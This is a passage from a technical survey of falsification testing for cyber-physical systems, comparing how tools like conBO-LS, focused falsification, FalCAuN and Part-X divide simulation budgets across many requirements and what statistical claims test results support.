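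The benchmarks also do not test the situation in which minBO helped most, where the parts of a specification differ in scale, as altitude and roll do on the F-16. The parts of CCx are all gaps between cars, and the parts of NNx are all positions of the magnet.

Other tools in the 2025 competition also did well on these specifications. On CCx under the fixed format, ForeSee needed a median of 124 simulations, ATheNA 150 and conBO-LS 225. ForeSee also pursues one chosen part of the formula at a time, but it found no violation of NNx in ten searches under the same format. ARIsTEO found one in all ten of its searches, with a median of five simulations. No single way of handling the parts of a formula was best on all three benchmarks.

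The simulation count also leaves out modelling time. For LS-emiBO on CCx under the free rule, simulation took only 21% of the total time, even though the method modelled just two parts in each round. Its mean of 211 simulations therefore took about as long as 1,010 simulations alone. Random sampling needed a mean of 801 and almost no other computation, so it was probably faster on that problem. On NNx, LS-emiBO's mean of 47 simulations took about as long as 126 alone, compared with 713 for random sampling, so it saved time as well as simulations. These conversions are rough because they assume that a simulation took equally long in both searches.

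### Breaking all the requirements of a model with one budget

In the 2025 competition, conBO-LS shared its 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements, which were joined into one conjunction. The conjunction for the transmission model had ten parts, made up of nine single requirements and AT6abc, which combines three of them.

A fair comparison is random sampling in which the monitor scores every run against all nine requirements. The competition report lists random sampling results for each requirement separately, with a limit of 1,500 simulations each. Since random sampling chooses inputs without regard to the requirement, one shared set of 1,500 simulations would do as well on average as a separate set for each requirement. The table shows how many of the ten searches found a violation of each requirement.

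| Transmission requirement | conBO-LS, free | Random, free | conBO-LS, fixed | Random, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First gear held for 2.5 s | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second gear held for 2.5 s | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Third gear held for 2.5 s | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fourth gear held for 2.5 s | 6 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
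| Speed below 35 for 4 s if engine speed stays low | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Speed below 50 for 8 s if engine speed stays low | 9 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed below 65 for 20 s if engine speed stays low | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Total out of 90 | 65 | 64 | 80 | 80 |

conBO-LS and random sampling have practically the same totals. Under the fixed format, conBO-LS broke the 120 km/h limit in half of its searches and random sampling never did, but conBO-LS broke the 50 km/h limit less often than random sampling. Most of the other requirements are easy to break. Under the fixed format, the median search broke five of the nine before conBO-LS had finished its starting points.

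conBO-LS did somewhat better on the cars. Under the fixed format, it broke CCx in all ten searches, compared with six for random sampling, and both methods always broke four of the five single requirements. The remaining one, on the gap between the last two cars, failed once under conBO-LS and never under random sampling.

Sharing the budget seems to have made conBO-LS less successful at falsifying the limit of 120. In the thesis, a search devoted to that limit falsified it in all ten repeats, with a median of 105 simulations under the fixed format. When the same limit was one part of a ten-part conjunction, only five of ten searches falsified it, after a median of 1,226 simulations, and none did under the free rule. The comparison is not exact, because the two sets of searches differ in their starting points and perhaps in the version of the method. Still, a budget of 1,500 simulations should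 have been enough to falsify a requirement that takes about 100 on its own. The searches most likely failed because they used their simulations on other parts of the conjunction.

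## Dividing the budget so that every requirement is pursued

A campaign needs a rule for dividing its simulations if it aims to find a violation of every requirement the system can break, not just one violation of the conjunction. Suppose a model has three requirements, A, B and C, and the campaign has a budget of 300 simulations. A search aimed at A finds a violation after 10 simulations, and a search aimed at B needs 120. No input violates C, although some come close. At the start, A has the lowest score. The table shows how different rules divide the simulations.

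| Rule | Aimed at A | Aimed at B | Aimed at C | Unused | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, up to 100 each | 10 | 100 | 100 | 90 | A |
| Jointly, stop at the first violation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 290 | A |
| Jointly, remove A once violated (B usually scores lower than C) | 10 | 120 | 170 | 0 | A and B |
| Jointly, remove A once violated (C usually scores lower than B) | 10 | 40 | 250 | 0 | A |

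Testing in sequence leaves 90 simulations unused, although B needed only 20 more. Removing A, as conBO-LS does, lets the joint search continue, but B and C can still mask each other. Whether the search then finds B depends on which of B and C has the smaller margin.

In the table, each simulation counts only toward the requirement it was aimed at, although a run aimed at C may also violate B.

### Focusing on one requirement at a time

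Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and Åkesson (2022), in *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification*, combine these ideas. Their method pursues one requirement at a time but scores each run against all those it has not yet violated:

1. Simulate corners of the input space. Stop early if a set number of corners in a row brings no new violation.
2. Run a sensitivity analysis to estimate which control points affect each requirement's score.
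3. Focus on the requirement with the lowest score so far. Put it on a "tabu list", so that the search doesn't choose it again before it has tried others.
4. Minimise that requirement's score with an optimiser called SNOBFIT, which also receives the scores from earlier runs. The optimiser controls only the influential control points, and the others take random values.
5. Switch when the requirement fails or its share of the budget runs out. Remove every requirement that the new runs violated and return to step 3.

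The random values in step 4 give other requirements a chance to fail by accident, and they guard against a mistake in the sensitivity analysis.

The analysis changes one control point at a time and divides the change in score by the change in input. If raising a throttle value from 40 to 60 lowers a speed margin from 12 to 6, the effect is −6/20 = −0.3. A path starts at a random input and changes each control point once, so 10 control points take 11 simulations. The analysis averages each control point's effect over many paths and drops the control points whose average is close to zero.

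Averaging an input's effects can hide its influence. If raising the throttle lowers the score on half the paths and raises it by the same amount on the other half, the effects cancel out. Averaging the absolute values of the effects would avoid this.

Step 3 compares scores across requirements, so the scores need a common scale. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues divide each predicate's margins by the largest absolute margin in the same run, which puts them between −1 and 1. This requires no knowledge of the system, but the divisor changes from run to run. For example, a run whose speed margin varies between 10 and 100 has a lowest normalised margin of 0.1. A run whose speed margin varies between 5 and 20 has a lowest normalised margin of 0.25, even though it came closer to a violation. A fixed divisor for each predicate, such as its limit, would keep the runs in the right order.

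### Results on 35 and 70 requirements

The benchmark is an automatic transmission with requirements modelled on those at Volvo. It includes 16 safety requirements, which no run should violate, and 19 activation requirements, which at least one run should satisfy. For a speed limit of 120, the activation requirement might be that the car exceeds 100 at some point. Activation requirements guard against vacuous testing, because a campaign in which the car never exceeds 100 barely tests the limit. To treat both kinds alike, the method negates each activation requirement and tries to falsify the negation.

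A larger version has 70 requirements and adds 11 artificial input signals, which raise the number of search dimensions from 10 to 43. The added requirements fail only if some of these signals stay in a middle range for a while, so tests that use only extreme input values cannot violate them. Both versions come with easier and harder thresholds.

The baseline uses 150 or 260 of its 3,000 simulations on corners and the rest on uniform random sampling. The table gives averages over ten repeats. An activation requirement counts as met if a run satisfied it or violated the safety requirement it belongs to. The last two columns give the average number of simulations before a requirement failed, excluding requirements that never failed.

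| Version | Safety violated, baseline | Safety violated, focused | Activation met, baseline | Activation met, focused | Simulations, baseline | Simulations, focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 requirements, easier | 14.9 of 16 | 15.5 | 19.0 of 19 | 19.0 | 137 | 262 |
| 35 requirements, harder | 12.8 of 16 | 13.1 | 16.9 of 19 | 16.8 | 187 | 267 |
| 70 requirements, easier | 23.9 of 32 | 23.9 | 32.7 of 38 | 32.4 | 479 | 623 |
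| 70 requirements, harder | 18.3 of 32 | 19.3 | 26.5 of 38 | 27.1 | 378 | 733 |

On average, focused falsification finds violations of at most one more safety requirement than the random baseline, and it takes longer to find them. Across all repeats, it found a violation that the baseline missed in 93 cases, and the baseline found one that it missed in 62. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues conclude that the baseline is surprisingly hard to beat. A random run tests all 70 requirements at once, whereas a focused run mainly tests one.

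The sensitivity analysis explains much of the delay. It takes almost 1,000 of the 3,000 simulations, and changing one input at a time produces runs that resemble each other. But leaving it out made the results worse. The analysis is also useful outside the search. At Volvo, a chart of which inputs affect which requirements helped people get an overview of a large model.

The searches focused on 243 requirements in total, about six per search, and ran roughly 300 simulations for each requirement. Only 51, about one in five, failed while the search was focusing on them, and another 24 failed later by accident. Of the requirements that did not fail during their period of focus, some may be impossible to violate and others may have needed more time.

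### Letting earlier results choose the requirement

A multi-armed bandit can replace the fixed periods of focus. In *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks*, Peltomäki and Porres train a separate test generator for each requirement, using the OGAN approach of a generator paired with a network that predicts robustness. In a warm-up period, the method trains all the pairs and runs the test with the lowest predicted score. It then trains only one pair per round:

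1. Choose a requirement at random, with a probability proportional to the number of earlier tests in which it had the lowest score.
2. Train that requirement's pair of networks and use its generator to propose a test.
3. Run the test, score it against every requirement and add one to the count of whichever requirement had the lowest score.

Suppose that after 20 tests, the counts for three requirements are 12, 8 and 0, so their probabilities are 60%, 40% and 0%. The third requirement gets no tests of its own until it has the lowest score in a test aimed at another requirement. The counts also come from comparing raw scores, so a requirement whose units give small numbers can have the lowest score in most tests.

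Peltomäki and Porres compared three versions on an artificial problem with three functions of three inputs, allowing 80 tests per search. A single generator trained on the minimum of the scores found a violation in 16 of 50 searches. Training all three generators in every round raised this to 39, and using the bandit raised it to 46. The difference between the last two is only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The bandit also needs less computation.

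This method seeks a single violation and stops as soon as any score reaches zero. Peltomäki and Porres argue that a search should concentrate on whichever requirement is easiest to break. The test problem suits that aim because only one of its three functions can fall below zero, while the other two never fall below 5. The bandit's success therefore shows that it can find the one breakable requirement, but not that it divides a budget well among several. To pursue every requirement, a tester would have to remove each requirement once it is violated, continue with the remaining generators, and give every remaining requirement a nonzero probability.

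Multi-Requirement Unified Search also uses OGAN and evaluates all the requirements together as a conjunction. *Unified Search for Multi-Requirement Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Winsten and Porres, 2025) tests it on the ARCH-COMP 2024 benchmarks. In the abstract, Winsten and Porres claim a high falsification rate on all the benchmarks with few simulations, but they give no figures there. Random sampling, which matched conBO-LS on the transmission in 2025, would again be the natural comparison.

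Another option is not to rank the requirements. *Parametric Falsification of Many Probabilistic Requirements under Flakiness* (2025) uses many-objective optimisation, which treats each requirement's score as a separate goal. It describes falsifying many requirements at once as an open problem when simulations are flaky, meaning that the same input can give different results.

### One learned model for many requirements

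The methods above learn how inputs affect scores, so most of what they learn applies to one requirement. FalCAuN, described in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020), learns how the system itself behaves. It builds a Mealy machine, which has a finite number of states and a table that gives the output and next state for each combination of current state and input. A program called a model checker can then determine whether any sequence of inputs makes the machine violate a requirement, without simulating the original system.

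FalCAuN repeats these steps:

1. Build a machine that agrees with the simulations run so far.
2. Check every remaining requirement against the machine. If the machine violates one, simulate the same inputs on the original system.
3. If the original also violates the requirement, record the violation and remove the requirement. Otherwise, use the new data to correct the machine.
4. If the machine satisfies all the remaining requirements, search for inputs on which it and the original system behave differently. A genetic algorithm guides this search towards low robustness, where a missed violation is most likely. Correct the machine with any difference found, or stop if there is none.

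Correcting the machine for one requirement can help with all the others. Waga tested this on sets of similar transmission requirements of the form "whenever the speed is below one threshold, it stays below another for the next few seconds". Each set contains a different number of combinations of thresholds and times. The table compares FalCAuN with Breach, which started a new search for each requirement. The times in the table are averages over ten repeats.

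| Requirements in the set | Violated by both tools | FalCAuN, minutes | Breach, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 12 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 18 | 18 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 31 | 8.0 | 36.3 |

The time FalCAuN takes hardly changes as the number of requirements rises to 18, whereas Breach's time grows roughly in proportion. Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison was set up. Breach did not score its runs against the other requirements in the set, even though a run that violates one requirement often violates others with nearby thresholds.

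On some harder sets, FalCAuN found more violations than Breach but took much longer. In one set of nine requirements, the car violates a requirement by reaching a high speed at some moment in the first 26 seconds and then slowing to a much lower speed by second 28. FalCAuN found violations of 6.9 of the nine requirements on average in 163 minutes, and Breach found violations of 2.6 in 22 minutes.

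### What the finite model leaves out

A Mealy machine needs a finite list of inputs and outputs, so FalCAuN has to simplify both. In Waga's experiments, the throttle was either 0 or 100 and the brake either 0 or 325, which gives four possible inputs at each of 30 time steps. With these inputs, FalCAuN cannot find a failure that needs half throttle. A requirement that applies only when the throttle is between 45 and 50 would pass vacuously in every run. FalCAuN also could not falsify the artificial requirements in the focused falsification benchmark if every signal could take only its two extreme values.

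The machine's outputs record only which side of each threshold a signal is on. If the speed thresholds are 100 and 120, the model checker cannot distinguish a speed of 101 from one of 119. A new requirement with a threshold of 110 would need a finer division of speeds and more learning. The genetic algorithm still uses the exact robustness, so the search in step 4 can distinguish a near miss from a large margin.

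Time is discrete too. The machine cannot represent an input that switches between two steps, and a brief peak between two observations goes unrecorded.

To test whether a learned machine can be reused for later requirements, Waga took ten machines learned from the set of 36 requirements and checked four new requirements against each. The checks found 34 possible violations, but only five occurred in the original system, all violations of the requirement that speed stay below 90. Most of the others were near misses, with average margins of about 3 to 4. A machine learned earlier is therefore a good source of starting inputs, but it still needs correcting for each new requirement.

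Checking requirements while the learned model is still incomplete can save queries. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, tested this on 77 models of network protocols and embedded controllers. Where the full model could be learned, checking each intermediate model found violations with 3% of the queries needed when checking only the final model. They also added a monitor that checks every output against the specification, including outputs from queries made only for learning. These systems have finitely many states, so the saving may be smaller for a car or an aircraft.

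### When a rule misdirects the budget

A requirement that cannot be violated can use up the budget if its score is often the lowest. When this happens, the search keeps running simulations aimed at that requirement while its lowest score stays at the same positive value. The same pattern appears when the search is stuck in a local minimum, so it is a reason to move on but does not show that the system is safe. To address this, the search can limit each period of focus and use a tabu list, then restart from a different input if simulations remain at the end.

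In one of Lidén Eddeland and colleagues' searches, the sensitivity analysis showed that no control point affected one requirement's score, possibly because that score changes only when the requirement fails. They suggest putting such a requirement on the tabu list immediately and leaving it to random exploration, since an optimiser would have no changes in the score to guide it.

If an easy requirement stays in the search after its first violation, the search keeps using its budget on that requirement because its negative score remains the lowest. The search then finds more violating runs but no violations of other requirements. Removing the requirement from the search fixes this, but the monitor should keep scoring it because it may fail together with another requirement in later runs.

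Near copies of an easy requirement can have the same effect. One of Waga's sets contains nine speed limits from 100 to 120. The limit of 100 always has the lowest margin, so a rule that picks the lowest score starts there and may then move up one limit at a time. Aiming at 120 first is better, because any run that reaches it breaks all nine. If the search can't reach 120, it can try a lower limit.

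A rule can also drop a requirement too early if its violations are rare. In the bandit example, the requirement with a count of zero would get no tests of its own. A tester can detect this by recording how many simulations the search aimed at each requirement and, for conditional requirements, how many runs met the condition.

A minimum share prevents any requirement from being dropped completely. If n requirements remain, the search can choose requirement i with probability

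pᵢ = r/n + (1 − r) × cᵢ/C

where r is the reserved share of the budget, cᵢ is the requirement's count and C is the sum of all the counts. With r = 0.3 and counts of 12, 8 and 0, the probabilities become 52%, 38% and 10%. Over the next 200 simulations, the third requirement would get about 20 instead of none.

With many requirements, each one's share becomes too small for an optimiser. Reserving 30% of 1,500 simulations for 58 requirements, for example, gives each fewer than eight. It would be better to spend the same 450 simulations on random inputs and score each run against all 58 requirements. If 1% of inputs violate a requirement, 450 random runs have a 99% chance of finding a violation. If only 0.1% do, the chance is 36%, and the requirement needs its own search.

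The tester can use the remaining simulations to focus briefly on each requirement in turn, then continue only where the search makes progress. With 20 requirements left and 2,000 simulations, each could get 50 at first, and the ten whose scores fell most relative to their starting values could get another 100 each. Measuring progress relative to the starting value prevents differences in units from deciding which requirements get more. This rule still favours requirements whose scores fall steadily, so finding a failure that comes without a gradual drop in score depends on the random runs.

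## What the results allow a tester to claim

However a campaign divides its budget, it produces a list of tested inputs and, if the monitor worked correctly, a score for every sub-specification on every run. The claims a tester can make from these results depend on whether any run failed and how the search chose the inputs.

### A replayed violation

The strongest claim a tester can make is that the model violates a requirement, and a single run is enough to show this. For example, if the score for the engine-speed limit is below zero again when the tester replays the input, the model violates that limit.

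The claim should name the sub-specification, so the replay has to score each part separately.

A replay can fail even when the violation is real. In the 2025 competition, the validation program rejected some of ARIsTEO's violations of a fuel-controller requirement because the recorded throttle angle was exactly 61.2 degrees, and the rules require it to be below that. Khandait and colleagues found that the tests had used slightly smaller angles, which were rounded up when exported to a text file. The program also rejected violations on the magnet that a manual check confirmed, and the organisers had no time to find out why. A tester should therefore store the input at full precision, together with the formula, the solver settings and the model version.

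### No violation in N random runs

If a fraction p of the permitted inputs violates the specification, N independent random inputs all comply with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If N = 300 runs produce no violation, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.99% of the permitted inputs violate the specification. If the share were larger, the chance of 300 runs without a violation would be less than 5%. For N = 16, about the number of simulations minBO needed to find a violation of the F-16's specification, the bound is 17%.

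With more than a few dozen runs, the bound is close to 3/N, so halving it takes twice as many runs. A bound of one in a million takes about three million runs, or 5.7 years at one minute each. Random sampling can rule out common failures with a practical number of runs, but not rare ones.

The 1% bound on failures applies only to inputs drawn the way the tester drew them. Drawing a throttle's control points uniformly produces many signals that no driver would, so the bound does not limit how often the car fails on the road. If the tester draws inputs from a model of real driving, the same formula bounds the share of drives that fail, provided the model is accurate. In either case, the bound does not cover signals that the chosen control points and interpolation cannot produce.

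### Bounds for several parts

If none of the 300 runs violated any sub-specification, the 1% bound on the violation rate holds for every sub-specification at once. An input that violates the engine-speed limit, for example, also violates the conjunction, so violations of the limit can't be more common than violations of the conjunction. This bound could apply to all 58 motor requirements at Volvo without a correction for multiple testing.

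If one part failed, the conjunction no longer has a clean record, and the tester has to make a separate claim about each of the others. Each claim has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be larger. The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing the 5% among the parts. For three parts and 300 runs, each part that did not fail gets the bound

p = 1 − (0.05/3)^(1/300) = 1.4%

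The divisor is three even though only two parts remain, because the tester did not know in advance which part would fail. The correction loosens the bound only slightly. Even with 58 parts, the bound would be 2.3%.

Only failures in the random runs affect the 1% bound. Suppose none of the 300 random runs violated the specification, but a guided search later found an input that breaks the engine-speed limit. The bound still holds for every part of the specification, including that limit. The model can violate the limit, but it does so on at most 1% of the inputs.

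### Why guided runs don't count towards the bound

The formula raises 1 − p to the power N. This is correct only if every run has the same chance of finding a violation, whatever the earlier runs returned. The runs of a guided search are, by design, not independent in this way. In the annealing search by Abbas and colleagues, for example, each new input depends on the earlier scores.

Suppose the only input is a constant throttle from 0 to 100, and the system violates its requirement when the throttle is between 90 and 95. With 300 random values, the chance that none falls in this range is about 2 in 10 million. An annealing search that starts near a local minimum at 30 and takes small steps could stay between 20 and 40 for all 300 runs. The formula would then give a bound of 1%, although 5% of the inputs violate the requirement.

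A guided search may be much more likely to find a violation than random sampling. But its chance of finding one depends on how the score varies across inputs, which the tester doesn't know, so there is no general formula for deriving a bound from guided runs that find no violation.

The tester should therefore calculate the bound from the independent runs alone. If a campaign starts with 100 random runs and continues with 1,400 guided ones, its bound is 3%, not the 0.2% that 1,500 random runs would give. The points in a Latin hypercube design aren't independent either, because each slice can hold only one. The random runs can still help the search as training data for a surrogate model.

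Testers can get some evidence of how well a guided search finds faults by planting known faults in copies of the model. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted faults, a clean result on the original is more reassuring than if it finds three. This evidence applies only to real faults that resemble the planted ones.

### When the campaign samples the sub-specifications

Some methods choose which sub-specifications to work on next, either at random or by an estimate. What a tester can then claim depends on whether the monitor still scores every run against every sub-specification.

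If the monitor checks every part of the specification on every run, sampling parts only changes where the search directs its effort. Suppose a specification has 20 parts and the search never selects the seventh. The monitor still checks that part on every run, so 300 random runs without a violation give it the same 1% bound as the others. The tester loses only the chance to find a rare violation by aiming the search at that part.

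If each run checks only the one part that the campaign sampled for it, some parts may never be checked. This can happen when a check is expensive, for instance because a person has to review a video of the run, or when a program scores only the selected part. With 20 parts and uniform sampling, a given part escapes all of 60 runs with probability 0.95^60, or 4.6%. The expected number of unchecked parts is

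20 × 0.95^60 = 0.92

and the chance that at least one remains unchecked is 64%. It takes 117 runs to be 95% sure of checking every part at least once, since 20 × 0.95^117 is just under 0.05.

Uneven sampling makes this worse. If an estimate gives one part only a 1% chance of being picked in each run, that part has a 55% chance of going unchecked in 60 runs. Checking the 20 parts in a fixed rotation avoids this by giving each part exactly three runs.

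Three clean random runs are still very little evidence, since they give a bound of 63% even before any correction for the number of parts. Scoring the same 60 random runs against every part would have given a bound of 4.9% for all 20.

The 60 single-part checks support one claim about all 20 parts together. Each check picks a random input and a random part, so finding no violations puts an upper bound of 4.9% on the share of inputs that violate a part, averaged across the 20 parts. But if 19 of the parts are never violated, the twentieth could be violated on 97% of inputs and the average would still be within that bound.

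### How Part-X estimates the violating share

Part-X tries to get more from guided runs by estimating how much of the input space violates the requirement. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, designed it because ordinary falsification gives no guarantee when it finds nothing, which keeps it out of certification. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Treat the whole input space as one undecided box.
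2. Cut each undecided box into equal pieces along a randomly chosen input. The experiments used two pieces.
3. Simulate a minimum number of inputs in each undecided box, then add more where the expected improvement is highest.
4. Fit a separate Gaussian process to the scores in each box. Use it to estimate a lower limit for the lowest score in the box and an upper limit for the highest.
5. Classify the box as satisfying if the lower limit is above zero, and as violating if the upper limit is below zero. Otherwise leave it undecided.
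6. Run some more simulations in the classified boxes, mainly where the model gives negative scores the most probability. Reopen a box if its classification no longer holds.
7. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, every box has a classification or the undecided boxes are too small to cut.

Suppose the model for one box predicts a lowest score of 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The lower limit is 3 − 1.96 × 1 = 1.04, so the box counts as satisfying. With a standard deviation of 2, the limit would be −0.92 and Part-X would cut the box again.

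Separate models help when the score jumps, for instance at a gear change, because a jump in one box doesn't distort the predictions in the others.

The result is the falsification volume. The simplest version adds up the volumes of the violating boxes and divides by the volume of the input space. Another version uses the Gaussian processes to count the inputs with a predicted score below zero, including those in undecided boxes.

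### Tests of Part-X

Pedrielli and colleagues first used three mathematical functions of two inputs, shifted so that each is negative for some inputs. They repeated every search 50 times with up to 5,000 evaluations and compared the estimates with a random sample of 150,000 points. The table converts their published areas into shares of the input space.

| Function | Random sample | Gaussian process estimate | Violating and undecided boxes |
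|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 40.7% | 40.7% | 47.5% |
| Goldstein–Price | 7.6% | 7.6% | 29.4% |
| Himmelblau | 17.0% | 17.7% | 32.0% |

The Gaussian process estimates are accurate, but counting every undecided box as violating can greatly overstate the violating share. For the Himmelblau function, the estimate is 0.6 percentage points above the random sample's, a difference of more than six times the sample's standard error. The 50 repeats still agreed with each other almost exactly, so agreement between repeats does not prove that an estimate is correct.

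The other test used the requirement that the F-16 not hit the ground. The search again varied the three initial angles, and the researchers changed the starting altitude to make crashes rarer. At each altitude, they ran 50 searches of up to 5,000 simulations each and compared the results with 250,000 random simulations.

The published volumes were apparently not divided by the size of the input space. For example, the random sampling figure at 2,338.2 feet is exactly what six crashes in 250,000 runs would give if the angles had the ranges used in ARCH-COMP. The table assumes those ranges to convert the volumes to shares of the input space.

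| Starting altitude, feet | Part-X searches with a crash | Random searches with a crash | Part-X estimate | Part-X upper bound | Share in random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 0.015% | 0.037% | 0.0072% |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 0.013% | 0.032% | 0.0024% |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 0.010% | 0.029% | 0 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0095% | 0.027% | 0 |
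| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.00001% | 0.00015% | 0 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Part-X is better than random sampling at finding rare crashes. At 2,338.4 feet, it found a crash in four searches, while 250,000 random runs found none.

Part-X's estimate of the share is less convincing near the threshold. Those 250,000 random runs found no violation at 2,338.4 feet, which puts the share there below 0.0012%, so Part-X's estimate of 0.010% is at least eight times too high. At 2,338.5 feet there is probably no violation. The lowest score the searches found there was 0.06 feet above zero, and the lowest score rises by about a foot for each foot of starting altitude. Part-X's estimate hardly changes between the two altitudes, even though a crash is probably possible only at the lower one.

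Pedrielli and colleagues call a result inconclusive when the search found no violation and the interval around the estimate includes zero. Engineers must then decide whether they can tolerate a violating share of the inputs as large as the interval's upper bound. If not, they can run more simulations in the boxes that the partition identifies as most likely to contain a violation.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

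Theorems for Part-X put an upper bound on how much of the input space it misclassifies. They assume that the input space is closed and bounded, that the score is bounded, and that the space divides into regions where the score is smooth. They also assume that a Gaussian process fitted to the first simulations in a box passes cross-validation, a check of its predictions on points left out of the fit.

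The theorems also assume that the parameters of each Gaussian process, such as how quickly similarity falls with distance, are known. This assumption is harder to accept because in practice Part-X estimates the parameters from the same few simulations. If it overestimates how smooth the score is, it can classify a box as satisfying even though the box contains a narrow violation.

Most of the bounds are also conditional on an event called Cₖ, in which the misclassified volume has stayed within a tolerance set by the user, so they assume nearly what a tester wants to establish. A later lemma bounds the probability of Cₖ, but its proof uses the conditional bounds again and treats the boxes as independent.

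The numbers are weak too. Each satisfying box multiplies the guaranteed probability by 1 − δ, where

δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n

Here n is the number of simulations in the box, α is the significance level and p is a probability taken from the box's Gaussian process. With n = 30, α = 0.05 and p = 0.5, δ is 0.38. Ten such boxes would reduce the guaranteed probability to 0.62^10, which is under 1%. The theorems describe what happens with very many simulations per box and guarantee almost nothing at the number of simulations testers ordinarily run.

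Pedrielli and colleagues calculated the 95% bounds in the F-16 table from the spread of the estimates over 50 repeats, not from these theorems. The bounds show how much the estimate varies, but not how far it is from the true value.

### Part-X's bounds in the 2025 competition

Part-X was the only tool in the 2025 competition that gave probabilistic guarantees. It could run up to 2,000 simulations per search. For most requirements, Khandait and colleagues published 95% bounds on the share of the input space that violates the requirement, but they did not analyse these bounds in depth. The table compares some of them with other results from the same competition.

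| Requirement | Input rule | Part-X searches with a violation | Part-X bounds | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.056% | Random sampling found none in 10 searches |
| Second gear held for 2.5 s | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average |
| All four gaps between cars above 7.5 (CCx) | Free | 9 of 10 | 0 to 0 | Random sampling succeeded in 7 of 10 searches |
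| Gap between last two cars regularly reaches 8 for 5 s | Fixed | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | FReaK succeeded in 10 of 10 searches |
| Steam condenser pressure | Free | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | FReaK succeeded in 10 of 10 searches |
| Gap between last two cars at most 40 | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 28% to 89% | Random sampling needed 16 simulations on average |

Part-X's bounds for the speed limit of 120 fit the other evidence. Its bounds for second gear can't be right, because Part-X found violations in every search, and the random results suggest that over 1% of the inputs violate the requirement. For the gap of 40, the random results suggest that about 6% of the inputs violate the requirement, far below Part-X's lower bound of 28%.

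An interval from 0 to 0 probably means that every repeat estimated a share of zero. If the competition team calculated its bounds from the spread between repeats, as in the F-16 tests, ten identical estimates would give an interval with no width even if they were all wrong. A tester should read "0 to 0" as "the models predicted no violations", which is much weaker than a proof that there are none. The same caution applies to the small upper bound for the condenser under the fixed format.

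The number of inputs probably explains much of the error. Part-X's original tests had two or three inputs, and Pedrielli and colleagues left larger problems for future work. Halving each of the 40 input ranges in the five-car benchmark would produce about a trillion boxes, while the budget was 2,000 simulations.

When a system has many inputs and testing finds no violations, 300 random runs therefore support a better claim than a Part-X interval. The 1% bound is modest, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the score. Part-X is more useful for finding rare violations and for showing engineers which region to examine next, especially when the system has few inputs.

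### Uncertainty estimates from SOAR

SOAR, which alternates global and local Bayesian searches, produces a global Gaussian process as well as a lowest score. A tester can use this process to calculate the probability of a violation at any untried input.

A map of these probabilities shows where to test next. But each probability is for a single input, and the chance that a violation exists somewhere is at least as high as the highest value on the map. It could be 20% or more even if no input has a probability above 2%. This overall chance depends on how strongly the scores at different inputs are related, which the model also has to estimate.

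The map can also be wrong where it shows little uncertainty, because a Gaussian process fitted to smooth behaviour can give a small standard deviation where the system switches abruptly. A tester can therefore use SOAR's estimates to choose the next test, but should not report them as a bound.

### Coverage of the input space

Coverage measures make a weaker kind of claim, about how widely the tests were spread. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, divide the space of input parameters into a grid and count the cells that contain at least one test. Their measure, cell occupancy, is

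H = log(occupied cells) / log(all cells)

In one experiment by Adimoolam and colleagues, the input was a pedal angle from 0 to 40 with ten control points, and each cell was 4 wide. Ten cells per control point give 10^10 cells. If 1,000 tests each fall in a different cell, they reach only one cell in ten million, but H = log(1,000)/log(10^10) = 0.3, which could be misread as 30% coverage. Adimoolam and colleagues use logarithms to keep the values in a convenient range, so a report should also give the number of cells reached and the total number of cells.

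A search that keeps entering new cells will provably find a violation eventually if the output depends continuously on the input, some violation survives small changes, and the grid is fine enough. The tester doesn't know how fine the grid must be, and the search may need billions of simulations. The proof gives no guarantee for a campaign that stops after 1,500.

Cell occupancy is more useful for guiding a search. Adimoolam and colleagues combined it with robustness to pick promising regions, then ran CMA-ES from the lowest-scoring inputs. On an engine controller, the combination found a violation with all four random seeds in under 3,000 seconds, while CMA-ES alone found none in 5,000. On a transmission, the combination again succeeded with all four seeds, while CMA-ES alone succeeded with two. These results suggest that spreading out the tests helps a search escape local minima, though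 four seeds is a small sample.

### Coverage of states and modes

Other measures are based on the states the system passes through. Some divide the state space into a grid and count the cells visited, while others measure how evenly the visited states are distributed or the size of the largest unexplored area. Adimoolam and colleagues object that a tester often can't observe the states of an industrial model, and that some regions may be unreachable, so a search that tries to fill them wastes simulations.

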